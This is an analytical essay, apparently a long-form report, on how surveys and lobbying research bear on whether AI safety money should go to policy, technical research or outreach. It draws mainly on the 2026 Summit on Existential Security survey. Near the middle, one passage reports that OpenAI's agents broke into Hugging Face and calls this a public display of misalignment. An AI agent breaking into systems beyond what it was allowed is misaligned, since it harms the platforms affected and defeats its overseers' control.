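Alexander let respondents decide for themselves what counted as a good outcome, so two people could both rate the improvement as worth 65 researchers while wanting opposite laws. Such disagreements are common. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

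By September the measure required developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks that covered catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that some safety advocates dislike it because of its block on state laws, although Trahan said it should "just be the start". Whether the measure improves policy depends partly on what the states would otherwise have done. Senate negotiators proposed a similar trade with stronger federal safety rules. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

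Other bills did not include that trade. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order shutdowns. According to Roll Call, no bill had a critical mass of support.

A donor to an advocacy group therefore funds that group's idea of better policy. Suppose the donor is 75% confident that the group's favourite law would help, and thinks it would otherwise do equal harm. The expected benefit is then half what it would be if the donor were certain. Technical research can also do harm, for example by making dangerous systems easier to sell, but a researcher whose method fails has usually just wasted time.

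Uncertainty about which policies would help is older than these bills. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent a survey commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy to 229 people it believed knew about AI governance and its long-term effects. Its report, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, says that 107 replied. They described their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could get through the development of transformative AI with good long-term results. They also said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe but less specific than a particular project.

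The survey's organisers called "limited strategic clarity" a key bottleneck for the field. They asked respondents to rate 53 candidate goals and suggest any that were missing, which they would have had little need to do if experts already agreed on which policies were improvements. This is indirect evidence of disagreement, because the public announcement describes the questions and Rethink Priorities set conditions on sharing the answers. It doesn't show how much the 107 respondents disagreed, or whether they disagreed about goals or only about priorities.

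The list also became outdated quickly. ChatGPT came out just after the survey, and a member of the Rethink Priorities team later wrote that this and other events had opened several policy windows, so new readers might notice odd omissions. The policies respondents considered good in 2022 or 2024 may not be the ones they would choose now.

### Whether a think tank could buy the improvement

Alexander defended the respondents by arguing that the leading think tanks, at $2 million to $5 million each, might deliver the 5-point improvement. At the survey's rate of $8.1 million for 5 points, each point is worth $1.62 million, so a think tank breaks even if it moves US policy by about 1.2 points on $2 million, or about 3.1 points on $5 million.

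These targets are more ambitious than they look. If improving policy by one standard deviation lowers existential risk by 5 percentage points, meeting them would lower it by about 0.15 and 0.39 points. A few organisations that each did this every year would soon remove a large part of the risk.

A think tank's reputation is also weak evidence of what the next grant will achieve. Its influence may come from staff and contacts that earlier donors paid for. If a new grant pays for one more report, the grant's value depends on how much that report will change, even if the organisation as a whole has moved policy by several points. But a grant that saves an effective think tank from closing could achieve far more per dollar than the think tank's past spending did on average.

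The targets are easier to judge as changes in a law's chance of passing. If a law would improve US policy by one standard deviation, from the middle of the range to the 84th percentile, the think tank with $2 million has to raise the law's chance of passing by 3.1 percentage points to break even. The one with $5 million has to raise it by 7.7 points. These targets don't depend on how much risk a one-standard-deviation improvement removes, because that number affects both sides of the comparison equally.

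### What lobbying changes

The closest estimate of how lobbying spending affects a bill's chance of passing comes from energy policy. Kang (2015) tracked 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008, including when they moved from one bill to another. She estimated that a single lobbying group would have to spend $3 million or more to change a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody else lobbied. Because supporters and opponents partly cancelled each other out, lobbying changed the average policy's chance by only 0.05 percentage points.

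At the survey's exchange rate, $3 million spent on the one-standard-deviation law has to raise its chance of passing by 4.6 percentage points. Kang's figure is 1.2 points, about a quarter of that. For 1.2 points to be enough, the law would have to be worth almost four standard deviations, which would make it better than 99.99% of possible policies.

Energy companies still profited from lobbying, with average returns that Kang estimated at 137% to 152%, because the policies were worth so much to them. People who fund AI lobbying can make the same argument, since even a tiny increase in the chance of preventing extinction is valuable. But this doesn't help a donor choose between lobbying and technical research, because both aim to prevent extinction.

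The EA Forum review gives a more favourable estimate. The reviewer assumes, with 95% confidence, that lobbying for a policy costs between $20,000 and $10 million and changes its chance of adoption by 0 to 5 percentage points. Under the distributions the reviewer chose, the average campaign costs about $1.6 million and raises the chance of adoption by 2.5 points. A law then has to be worth only about one standard deviation for lobbying to break even. The reviewer also assumes a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a policy does good or harm, which raises the break-even value to 1.2 standard deviations.

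Under these assumptions, a think tank could plausibly bring about the improvement, but under Kang's it almost certainly could not. Kang's numbers deserve more weight because she estimated them from data, while the reviewer was guessing, though trying to be conservative. But her study left out work that gets a policy onto the agenda or keeps it off, and she warned that this omission could matter. Think tanks do much of their work at that stage, so her figures may understate what think tanks achieve.

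Other research suggests that a campaign's direction matters more than its budget. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied 98 issues and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns changed nothing. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. When advocates did succeed, policy tended to change a great deal. The EA Forum reviewer adds that the book also found that defenders of the status quo usually won, and that advocates of change were more likely to have succeeded after four years than after two.

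For example, companies on both sides of the 2009 Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more than $700 million on lobbying, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago. The companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more, but those that expected to lose lobbied more effectively. Together, their lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%.

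Supporters of AI regulation usually have the harder task, because they want Congress to pass something new. They have the advantage when they defend existing state laws against federal bills that would override them. The lobbying research therefore suggests that a donor can achieve more per dollar by protecting a good state law than by promoting a federal one of equal value.

The reviewer was 85% confident that lobbyists can change policy by giving politicians information, but thought the evidence was much worse than in other areas of social science and knew of no controlled experiments. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four such experiments. Three lobbyists in two state legislatures gave randomly chosen legislators expert information about pending bills. None of the experiments found a significant effect on whether legislators cosponsored the bills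 or tweeted their support.

In one experiment, a legislative staffer and a lobbyist gave different legislators the same information about bills on veterans' affairs. Legislators supported 27% of the bills when the staffer briefed them, 14% when the lobbyist did, and 16% when no one did. Part of the staffer's lead came from chance in which bills were drawn, and after adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues put the effect at 4 percentage points. If Congress works the same way, a donor might achieve more by helping AI experts get jobs on legislators' staffs than by hiring lobbyists. The three lobbyists had good connections, but none was a hired professional who takes on one issue at a time, so the comparison doesn't cover that kind of lobbyist.

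Information had a larger effect in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 municipalities, in which telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to use them. Only 38% of invited mayors attended the information session, so inviting mayors raised adoption by only 4 points on average, according to *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. Reminder letters are cheap and meet little opposition. Rules that cost AI companies money would probably meet more, and J-PAL cautions that policymakers may respond differently to evidence on more controversial policies.

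Think tanks can also try to influence the agencies that write detailed rules after Congress passes a law. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on federal regulation and used language models to match comments to the provisions they discussed. Agencies adopted wording from about 11% of the matched comments on provisions they rewrote and 26% of those on provisions they added. Some agencies may have been planning the same changes anyway, so the share of comments that made a difference is probably lower.

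Earlier research on comments is less encouraging. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. It also cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, the kind a think tank is well placed to write.

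Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on AI and found that universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources than businesses did in comments of equal length. They did not measure whether agencies acted on any of this material. Detailed comments cost far less than a campaign to pass a law, so a think tank could justify the expense with a much smaller change in policy. But agencies can write binding rules only where Congress has given them the authority, and the bills that would grant it for the most dangerous AI systems did not yet have enough votes.

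## The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked a more senior group than the blog readers Alexander surveyed which kinds of work should get more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top, while technical research ranked tenth out of 14.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences for effective altruists, holds the summit for people who work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees before the event and published the answers of the 59 who consented. They called the group "leaders and key thinkers" and acknowledged that leaving out the others added to the bias of the guest list. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the published summary. The organisers checked its claims by hand and found no errors.

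Some people at the summit may not be leaders. According to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, the announcement of an earlier edition, a committee of eight advisers picked some of that year's guests, and about 25 other people recommended contacts who might be less well known. CEA said it wanted to connect people working on the risks themselves with people working on the field as a whole, rather than gather those doing the most valuable work. It expected about 160 attendees, so if the 2026 summit was the same size, the 59 survey respondents were a little over a third of the guests.

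### The two questions about resources

In one question, the organisers asked whether "the community tackling x-risks" (existential risks) should, "on the current margin", "direct more or less resources towards addressing" each of several risk categories and fields. Respondents chose from five answers, which the organisers scored from −2 for "Much less" to +2 for "Much more".

| Category | Meaning | Mean score |
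|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | People use AI to seize lasting power, for example in a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Better futures | Work to make the long-term future good, beyond avoiding catastrophe | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | AI systems with the wrong goals take control from people | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 answered "More" or "Much more" when asked about work on human takeover. The mean answer for misaligned AI was close to neutral, at −0.14 on a scale where "Less" is −1, neutral is 0 and "More" is +1.

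In the other question, the organisers listed 14 sub-fields and asked which one respondents thought "is most important to direct significantly more resources to", though each person could choose up to three. Fifty-eight people answered. The top tier was advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and China-US relations. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research.

These sub-fields don't correspond exactly to policy work, technical research and public outreach. "Policy and governance" could include both policy research and advocacy. "Advocacy" could mean lobbying legislators or campaigning to the public, so some votes for it may have been for outreach. Corporate advocacy, which presses AI companies to behave differently, is policy work only if it also aims to change what governments do. The result is therefore clearer for technical research than for the comparison between policy work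 and outreach.

### How firm the 15% is

Fifteen per cent of 58 people is about nine. If the organisers had drawn those 58 at random from a large population of similar leaders, the share of that population who would choose technical research could easily be higher or lower. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

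where *p* is the observed share (9/58), *n* is the number of people (58) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is roughly 8% to 27%.

So chance alone is unlikely to have hidden a majority for technical research. But technical research could be about as popular as the average sub-field. If all 58 people used their three votes, the average sub-field received votes from 21% of them, which is well inside the range. The rank of tenth is even less certain than the percentage, because neighbouring sub-fields may be only one or two votes apart.

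The four most popular sub-fields averaged at most 30 votes each, or about half of the respondents. Nine sub-fields received at least as many votes as technical research. Even if the five just above it received only nine votes each and the four below it received none, only 120 votes were left for the top four. Respondents leaned towards institutional work but disagreed about which kind.

The Wilson interval accounts only for random sampling error, and these people were not a random sample. People in government or at AI companies, for instance, may have had more reason to keep their answers private.

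### Why the answers don't rank the work by importance

The organisers asked where significantly more resources should go, so a respondent could think technical research mattered most on the list and still leave it out of their answer. Anyone who knew the research and advocacy budgets in the invented example would have done so.

Because respondents could choose only three sub-fields, the results also don't show how they ranked the rest. If every respondent had considered technical research the fourth-best use of additional resources, it would have received no votes and finished last, even though everybody preferred it to ten other sub-fields. The survey also divided institutional work into several entries, so someone who saw policy as the priority could use all three votes on policy and governance, advocacy, and China-US relations.

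"Significantly more" means a larger increase than one more dollar. In the invented example, advocacy keeps its advantage only until its budget has quadrupled, so a donor would be wrong to increase it tenfold. Respondents who took "significantly" seriously had to consider how much new money or how many new people a sub-field could use well. Others may have named the sub-field that seemed most neglected.

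The word "resources" was ambiguous too. Attendees who wrote memos for the summit broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent rather than funding. One respondent called the sub-field question "highly contingent" on who was giving the money and how. This person rated work on China-US relations highly and wanted to recruit experienced people who could found and lead organisations. The respondent thought most existing fellowships served as internship programmes for the AI companies.

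The supply of new researchers somewhat supports the idea that leaders passed over technical research because it was already growing. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year, compared with a few hundred in policy and governance. But the same review found a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise the newcomers. A leader could therefore see little need for more trainees and still want much more money for experienced researchers. The survey had only a single entry for technical research, so leaders could not express this distinction.

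Others based their choices on a plan for how events might unfold. One wanted to help society prepare to respond well to a crisis short of an existential catastrophe, and thought the aftermath would depend heavily on initial conditions. This is close to treating better policy as a way to prepare for a crisis.

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, thought this and related incidents seemed to match what an old forum post had called "a non-existential public display of misalignment". Rodriguez wrote that many people in AI safety had responded to the incidents, but that they might have been better placed if more of them had read the post. This somewhat supports the respondent's plan, but doesn't show whether more advocacy beforehand would have changed what governments did.

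Election funding has also changed since February. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), AI safety super PACs had "emerged as a major funding force" in the midterms by mid-October, while the main pro-industry committee reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Leaders who chose advocacy because it received so little money might answer differently now, at least about elections.

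Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the survey. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 LessWrong essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites the survey as showing that advocacy, policy and governance were the top priorities, and argues that extra effort does more good in advocacy and engagement than in research. The essay criticises policy research as well as technical research, arguing that AI governance already has too many researchers for each advocate. The survey offers little support for the criticism of policy research, which falls under "policy and governance", a category that also finished in the top tier.

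### The split over misaligned AI

The slight lean against work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. They asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036.

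Respondents who answered 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI takeover, while those who gave a later year leaned substantially towards fewer. The two groups' expectations may have differed less than this suggests, because the cutoff was close to the median and the definition included physical work. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. A person who answered 2034 could therefore have expected AI to do nearly all office work by 2032, and been in the later group only because of doubts about robots.

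Differences in how dangerous people thought AI was probably explain only part of the split. Respondents gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher figures, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation. People who expected AGI later may also have thought that companies had time to solve the problem themselves. In their memos, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some considered it solvable and thought that worrying behaviour in recent models had been largely fixed, while others thought that current models were misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones.

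Governments can also act against the danger of misaligned AI, so its low score doesn't mean that respondents opposed technical research. One respondent wanted "much more" work on slowing or pausing AI development and would have made it a category of its own. However, the high score for human takeover may help explain why technical research did badly. Making an AI system obey its owner does nothing to stop an owner who wants to seize power, and could even help them. Laws, courts and well-informed officials are the more obvious defence. One respondent who wanted more work on human takeover also thought it might be easier for politicians and the public to understand.

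If that explanation is right, people who answered "More" or "Much more" on human takeover should have chosen technical research less often than others did. The organisers could check this by matching each person's answers to the two questions. If the answers are connected, anything that inflated concern about human takeover could also have lowered the vote for technical research.

### Invitations and memos

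One critic argued that the choice of attendees and the reading list had skewed the results. The critic thought CEA had selected heavily for people who shared the views common among effective altruists and at two offices where many of them work, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. Several widely read memos by prominent members of that circle then urged attendees to make AI-enabled human takeover a priority, and the organisers put these memos on the reading list. The critic called the result an echo chamber, saying the organisers had chosen people partly for their views, told them to read memos promoting those views, polled them, and announced that the field's leaders agreed.

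Rodriguez agreed that the agenda included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos stressed it, and that some people answered the survey after reading them. But the organisers chose which memos to feature only at the start, and soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos calling for more attention to the risks from aligned AI, which include human takeover, did very well in the voting, while some of the organisers' picks did less well.

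Rodriguez also pointed out that disputes over how the community divided its resources had partly prompted the survey, so many respondents probably already had opinions. Many had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though Rodriguez didn't have complete data on this. Rodriguez thought the effect was real but smaller than the critic implied.

The votes for the memos are a weak defence, because attendees would probably have liked the argument if CEA had invited people inclined to agree with it. The point about timing is better because it can be tested. If people who answered before the memos appeared gave human takeover as much priority as those who answered afterwards, the reading list can't have mattered much. The original objection to the guest list would still apply.

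The critic also offered what they called a wild guess, that respondents might have read "on the current margin" in different ways. Some might have imagined the whole field growing and voted for more of nearly everything. Others might have imagined a fixed total, where more for one risk means less for another. People who want the same thing could therefore give opposite answers. For example, someone who hopes the field will grow by half, and work on misaligned AI by a tenth, wants more money for that work but a smaller share, so they would answer "More" on the first reading and "Less" on the second.

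This makes the −0.14 hard to interpret, since its sign could depend on how many people chose each reading. It affects the difference between people who expected AGI early and late less, unless those who expected it later were also more likely to imagine a fixed total. The order of the risks is also fairly reliable, because a respondent would normally have applied the same reading to all of them. In the question about sub-fields, each person had only three choices, so nobody could vote for more of everything.

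### Schools of thought the summit may have missed

Rodriguez had defended the selection as fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter replied that this missed the point, because several other schools of thought also claim to care about existential risk:

- the circle around MIRI;
- the circle around Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems;
- academic machine learning researchers;
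- people who study how many AI systems and human institutions interact, a loosely defined group in which the commenter included themselves;
- people who share Anthropic's outlook, and who are more favourable to racing ahead in AI than the circle the critic had described.

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented, but did not claim that this was enough. The first critic had estimated that the people CEA invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. If that is right, and if 15% of that part of the field would choose technical research, the share for the whole field could be from about 5% to about 75%, depending on how many of the others would choose it.

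The missing people probably wouldn't all have voted the same way. MIRI and Pause AI both campaign for governments to restrain AI companies, so their supporters would probably have voted for advocacy. Academic researchers and people close to Anthropic might have given technical research more votes. Adding all five schools could therefore have left the ranking much the same while increasing disagreement among respondents.

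The commenter who listed the schools was more worried about seniority. They thought each school had only a few real thought leaders, and said that any gathering as large as the summit would average their answers with those of many others. They suggested that a better test of diversity was whether CEA had invited the strongest critics of the consensus, such as Holly Elmore from the Pause AI circle, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka from MIRI's, and Dan Hendrycks from academic machine learning. They didn't know who had been invited but expected the summit to do "not great, not terrible".

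Other readers noted that people seldom become AI safety leaders unless they already think AI is dangerous and expect it soon. Researchers who worry mainly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. One commenter contrasted the summit with a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers from autumn 2023, in which the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. That survey used a different definition and predates much of AI's recent progress, so the gap may well be smaller now. But many of the people the summit's organisers counted as expecting AGI late would have been among the earliest in the 2023 survey. If researchers with still later dates followed the same pattern, a broader survey would show less support for work on misaligned AI than the summit did.

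## How far the rankings hold from one survey to the next

In February 2026, field leaders ranked advocacy and policy near the top and technical research tenth out of 14. Earlier surveys can't directly confirm or refute that order, because their organisers mostly asked which people the field should recruit, or asked only about technical research.

### Whom to recruit

The Meta Coordination Forum brings together people who run organisations in the effective altruism community. In 2023 its organisers wrote to 54 AI safety experts, at employers that included OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 19 replied. Justen, Base and Li, the CEA staff who analysed the replies, reported which groups the experts thought should get more or less "AI safety outreach", meaning recruitment rather than public outreach. Respondents had to assume the outreach was good and allow for how hard each group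 was to reach.

The experts wanted information security specialists most, followed by machine learning academics and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Governance specialists ranked current policymakers second, and technical specialists ranked them joint third with the academics. Both groups therefore ranked policymakers at least as high as academics, yet the poll's overall summary lists academics near the top and omits policymakers. Justen and colleagues may have counted the answers differently for the summary and for the group rankings.

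A year later, 25 people at the 2024 forum rated policy and media skills above most technical skills. They scored each skill from 1 to 7 by how valuable recruiting for it would be over the next five years (Moss and Sleegers, 2025, *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*). Averages ran from 6.8 for leadership and strategy to 3.0 for philosophical training. But the question covered the whole effective altruism movement, which also works on global health and animal welfare. Respondents wanted only 26.8% of the movement's resources to go to AI, so some of the demand for policy experts may have come from people who wanted better laws on farming.

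Attendees also compared the value of outreach to different audiences. If a person doing excellent outreach to undergraduates at the top 20 universities was worth 1, the median respondent valued the same work with current policymakers at 5, with sympathetic media at 5.5 and with very wealthy people at 7.5. The values for most groups of students and academics were between 1.5 and 2.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about hiring. Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that these leaders had trouble finding people with policy experience, as well as chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who knew the field. One to three years of policy work seemed to be enough. This suggests the shortage extends well below the level of the "extraordinary" policy people in Alexander's 2024 survey.

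### What prevents a catastrophe

Interviewers can better gauge the importance of each kind of work by asking how it would avert a disaster. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them to imagine that AI safety work had prevented an existential catastrophe and to explain what it had achieved. Eight stressed technical solutions, seven stressed regulation and six stressed spreading safe habits among AI developers. Some gave more than one answer.

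A lead of one person among 17 is too small to rank technical research above policy. Five of the eight who named technical research were also thinking of safety tests, which could help governments enforce rules. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, saw public outreach as a route to regulation, arguing that an informed public would press governments to act. These answers don't establish where additional funding should go, because people were describing what had worked in an imagined success and had no budget to allocate.

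The largest set of ratings leaves out policy altogether. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers, many of them authors of important papers, and 53 rated some of 105 technical areas. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
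- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the average ratings for importance and tractability gave a score for "promise" out of 25. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), but only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. If a fourth person had rated its importance 3, it would have fallen to joint fourth.

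Evaluations ranked highly across the surveys. Six of the ten most promising areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, of about 125 alignment researchers, whose favourites were evaluations and interpretability. Interpretability's ranking was less consistent. Six of McLean's interviewees named it the most promising direction, more than chose any other, while respondents who had to consider what $10 million would buy rated some closely related work as important but hard to advance on that budget.

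The table sets these surveys beside the ones from 2024 and 2026 that compared the kinds of work more directly.

| Year and respondents | Question | Unit or scale | Options | Policy work | Technical research | Public outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: 19 AI safety experts | Which groups need more outreach? | More or less | Groups to recruit | Policymakers second among governance specialists, joint third among technical ones | Machine learning doctoral students joint third and joint first | No result reported |
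| 2023–24: 17 interviewees | How did AI safety work prevent a catastrophe? | People raising each theme | Open | 7 | 8 | Raised as a route to regulation |
| 2024: 50 blog readers | How much is each good worth? | One typical researcher | People, organisations, money, policy changes | Typical recruit 0.7; extraordinary recruit 15; 5-point improvement 65 | Typical researcher 1 | Good explainer 2; journalist 1.2; protests 0.8 |
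| 2024: about 125 alignment researchers | How promising is each direction? | Five-point scale | Technical directions | Left out | Evaluations and interpretability at the top | Left out |
| 2024: 25 forum attendees | Which skills are most valuable to recruit? | 1 to 7 | Skills, for the whole movement | Near the top | Most technical skills lower | Media skills near the top |
| 2024: the same 25 | How valuable is outreach to each audience? | Outreach at top universities | Audiences | Policymakers 5 | Students and academics mostly 1.5 to 2 | Media 5.5 |
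| 2025: 53 technical experts | How important is each area, and would $10 million help? | Product of two scores | 105 technical areas | Left out | Scaling patterns first, then evaluations | Left out |
| 2025: 38 leaders of organisations | Who is hardest to hire? | Frequent answers | Kinds of applicant | People with policy experience among the hardest | Not among the hardest | Not among the hardest |
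| 2026: 58 field leaders | Which sub-fields most need significantly more resources? | Up to three votes | 14 sub-fields | Top tier | Tenth, with 15% | Possibly counted under "advocacy" |

### Why the results differ

A shortage of people and a shortage of money lead to different rankings. If experienced policy staff are scarce, they will rank near the top in a survey about recruitment. The same work could rank lower in a survey about grants, because an organisation that can't hire anybody can't spend the money well. Advertising could rank higher for grants than for recruitment, since a small team can spend millions. When Justen and colleagues asked in 2023 what was going badly in AI safety, the answers included too much funding. But the organisations at the 2024 forum thought they could productively use another $86 million within a year. Most of the pre-2026 evidence in the table concerns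 people, so it can't be used to rank grants.

The value of a recruit also differs from the value of putting extra resources into that kind of work, because recruits cost different amounts. Alexander's respondents valued a typical policy recruit at 0.7 researchers. At $20,000 to $25,000 for an extra place on a research programme, a donor who accepts that valuation would still do better to fund a policy fellowship if it can find and train a recruit for less than about $14,000 to $17,500.

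The results also depend on whether respondents had a limited budget to divide. O'Brien and colleagues gave each technical area its own hypothetical $10 million, so rating one area highly took nothing from the others, and 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability. This is good evidence that technical researchers can see uses for more money. It doesn't conflict with the 2026 vote, in which choosing technical research used up one of three votes. The 2023 survey fell in between, because respondents could ask for more outreach to many groups, but the organisers asked them to choose "Much more" for at most four.

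Small changes to a question can also change where policy ranks. When people in McLean's interviews explained how a catastrophe might be averted, only one fewer person mentioned regulation than technical solutions. McLean then asked which "research direction (or other activity)" would reduce existential risk most. Six people named interpretability, four named governance research and four named testing models from the outside. The wording emphasised research, so someone who believed in lobbying had less reason to mention it. AE Studio took its survey options from an existing review of alignment research and warned that the results reflected that framework. Most researchers in its survey doubted that current approaches covered the full range of plausible ones.

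Different groups of respondents can give different answers to nearly the same question. In 2023 AI safety experts said that between about 20% and 100% of the effective altruism community's resources should go to AI safety over the next year or two. In 2024 the forum's attendees said about 5% to 45% for the next five years. The experts worked on AI, while the attendees included people responsible for the community as a whole. The 2024 forum also invited communications staff and fundraisers because it focused on those subjects, and Moss and Sleegers thought this might have raised the figures for media and wealthy donors. The narrow lead of media over policymakers, 5.5 to 5, is therefore almost no use as a ranking.

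Some of the movement in the rankings probably reflects real events. About five of the 2023 experts thought the next few months were an especially good time for policy work. Reasons for hurrying included a UK summit and the coming US election. Several of McLean's interviewees thought the field had been wrong to neglect policy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, estimates that the supply of technical trainees has since grown to thousands a year. It counted only 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance, at least a few of which accepted fewer people than they had room for. Its author found little recent public information about policy hiring, and the most comprehensive account dated from 2023. It is therefore plausible that policy has become relatively more neglected, but nobody has measured the change well.

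### Contradictions and different questions

The two 2024 surveys asked different questions about policy people, which can explain why they seem to disagree. Alexander's respondents valued a typical policy recruit below a typical researcher, while the forum's attendees rated policy expertise above most technical skills. Alexander's respondents were judging an ordinary newcomer, whereas the attendees were rating a skill, which naturally brings to mind someone who has it. When Alexander asked about an extraordinary policy person, the median answer was 15 researchers. Both groups can believe that policy experts are very valuable and that most beginners aren't experts.

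Answers within the forum survey show a similar difference. Attendees valued outreach to some audiences at more than five times the baseline, but when they compared the lifetime impact of one recruit from different groups, the highest median was three times the impact of a typical attendee at an effective altruism conference, which doctoral students at the top three machine learning programmes reached. Outreach can have value without recruiting anyone, since one meeting with a policymaker can affect a law. Moss and Sleegers thought differences between the audiences probably explained most of the gap, though respondents may also have felt freer to give large numbers when rating outreach than when rating people.

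There is stronger, though not conclusive, evidence of a change in priorities between 2023, when machine learning students were among the most wanted recruits, and 2026, when technical research came tenth. The growth in training programmes could explain the drop. But students trained in machine learning can also work on policy, and the 2026 leaders were voting on resources in general. A leader could have voted against more money for technical research while still wanting to recruit the best students.

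No two surveys in the table show similar people ranking policy, technical research and public outreach differently at about the same time, so none of them contradict each other on these options. There are clear disagreements within surveys, however. Six of McLean's interviewees were enthusiastic about interpretability, but two others opposed that enthusiasm. Seven stressed regulation, while two said they were unenthusiastic about it. The different shares of resources for AI in 2023 and 2024 probably also show a real disagreement between AI specialists and leaders of the wider community. AE Studio found a related gap in a separate survey of about 250 effective altruists. Respondents expected their peers to consider AI risk one of the most promising causes, but the peers preferred global health and animal welfare.

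### Agreement between groups and across years

Technical and governance specialists agreed fairly closely in 2023. Both groups ranked information security experts first or joint first and placed policymakers and machine learning students among their leading choices. Alexander's 2024 survey gives some support for this, because his results also differed little between people with policy experience and people with technical experience.

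This agreement is encouraging but weak. Eleven of the 2023 respondents worked on governance and 11 on technical matters, with three people working on both. If those three counted in each group, more than a quarter of each was identical to the other. Chance could also hide quite large differences. Suppose that answers within each group had a standard deviation of one point. For two separate groups of 11, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

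√(1/11 + 1/11) = 0.43 points

so only a gap of about 0.9 points would stand out at the usual 95% level. Justen and colleagues warned that the differences they found might not mean much, and the same caution applies to the differences they didn't find.

Beliefs about AI may divide people more than their jobs do. The clearest known split in 2026 was over resources for misaligned AI, between people who expected AGI by 2032 and those who expected it later. A survey that grouped respondents only by profession could miss such a split.

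No organiser has repeated a question comparing the three kinds of work, so it is harder to judge whether the rankings are stable over time. The forum surveys did repeat a set of statements about AI safety and effective altruism in 2023 and 2024. The only significant change was in support for promoting AI safety more than other ideas in effective altruism, which fell by over a point on a seven-point scale. Moss and Sleegers cautioned that the invitation list might explain the drop, and that with so few people they could detect only large changes. They also found that leaders assigned AI a similar share of resources in 2024 and in a 2019 survey, even though ChatGPT was released in between.

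The demand for information security seems to have lasted longest. It ranked first in the 2023 survey, and in 2026 *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reported that nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' board required security skills. But steady demand for one kind of expert reveals little about how policy, technical research and outreach rank, since security experts protect AI companies' systems and also advise regulators.

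### One person asked twice

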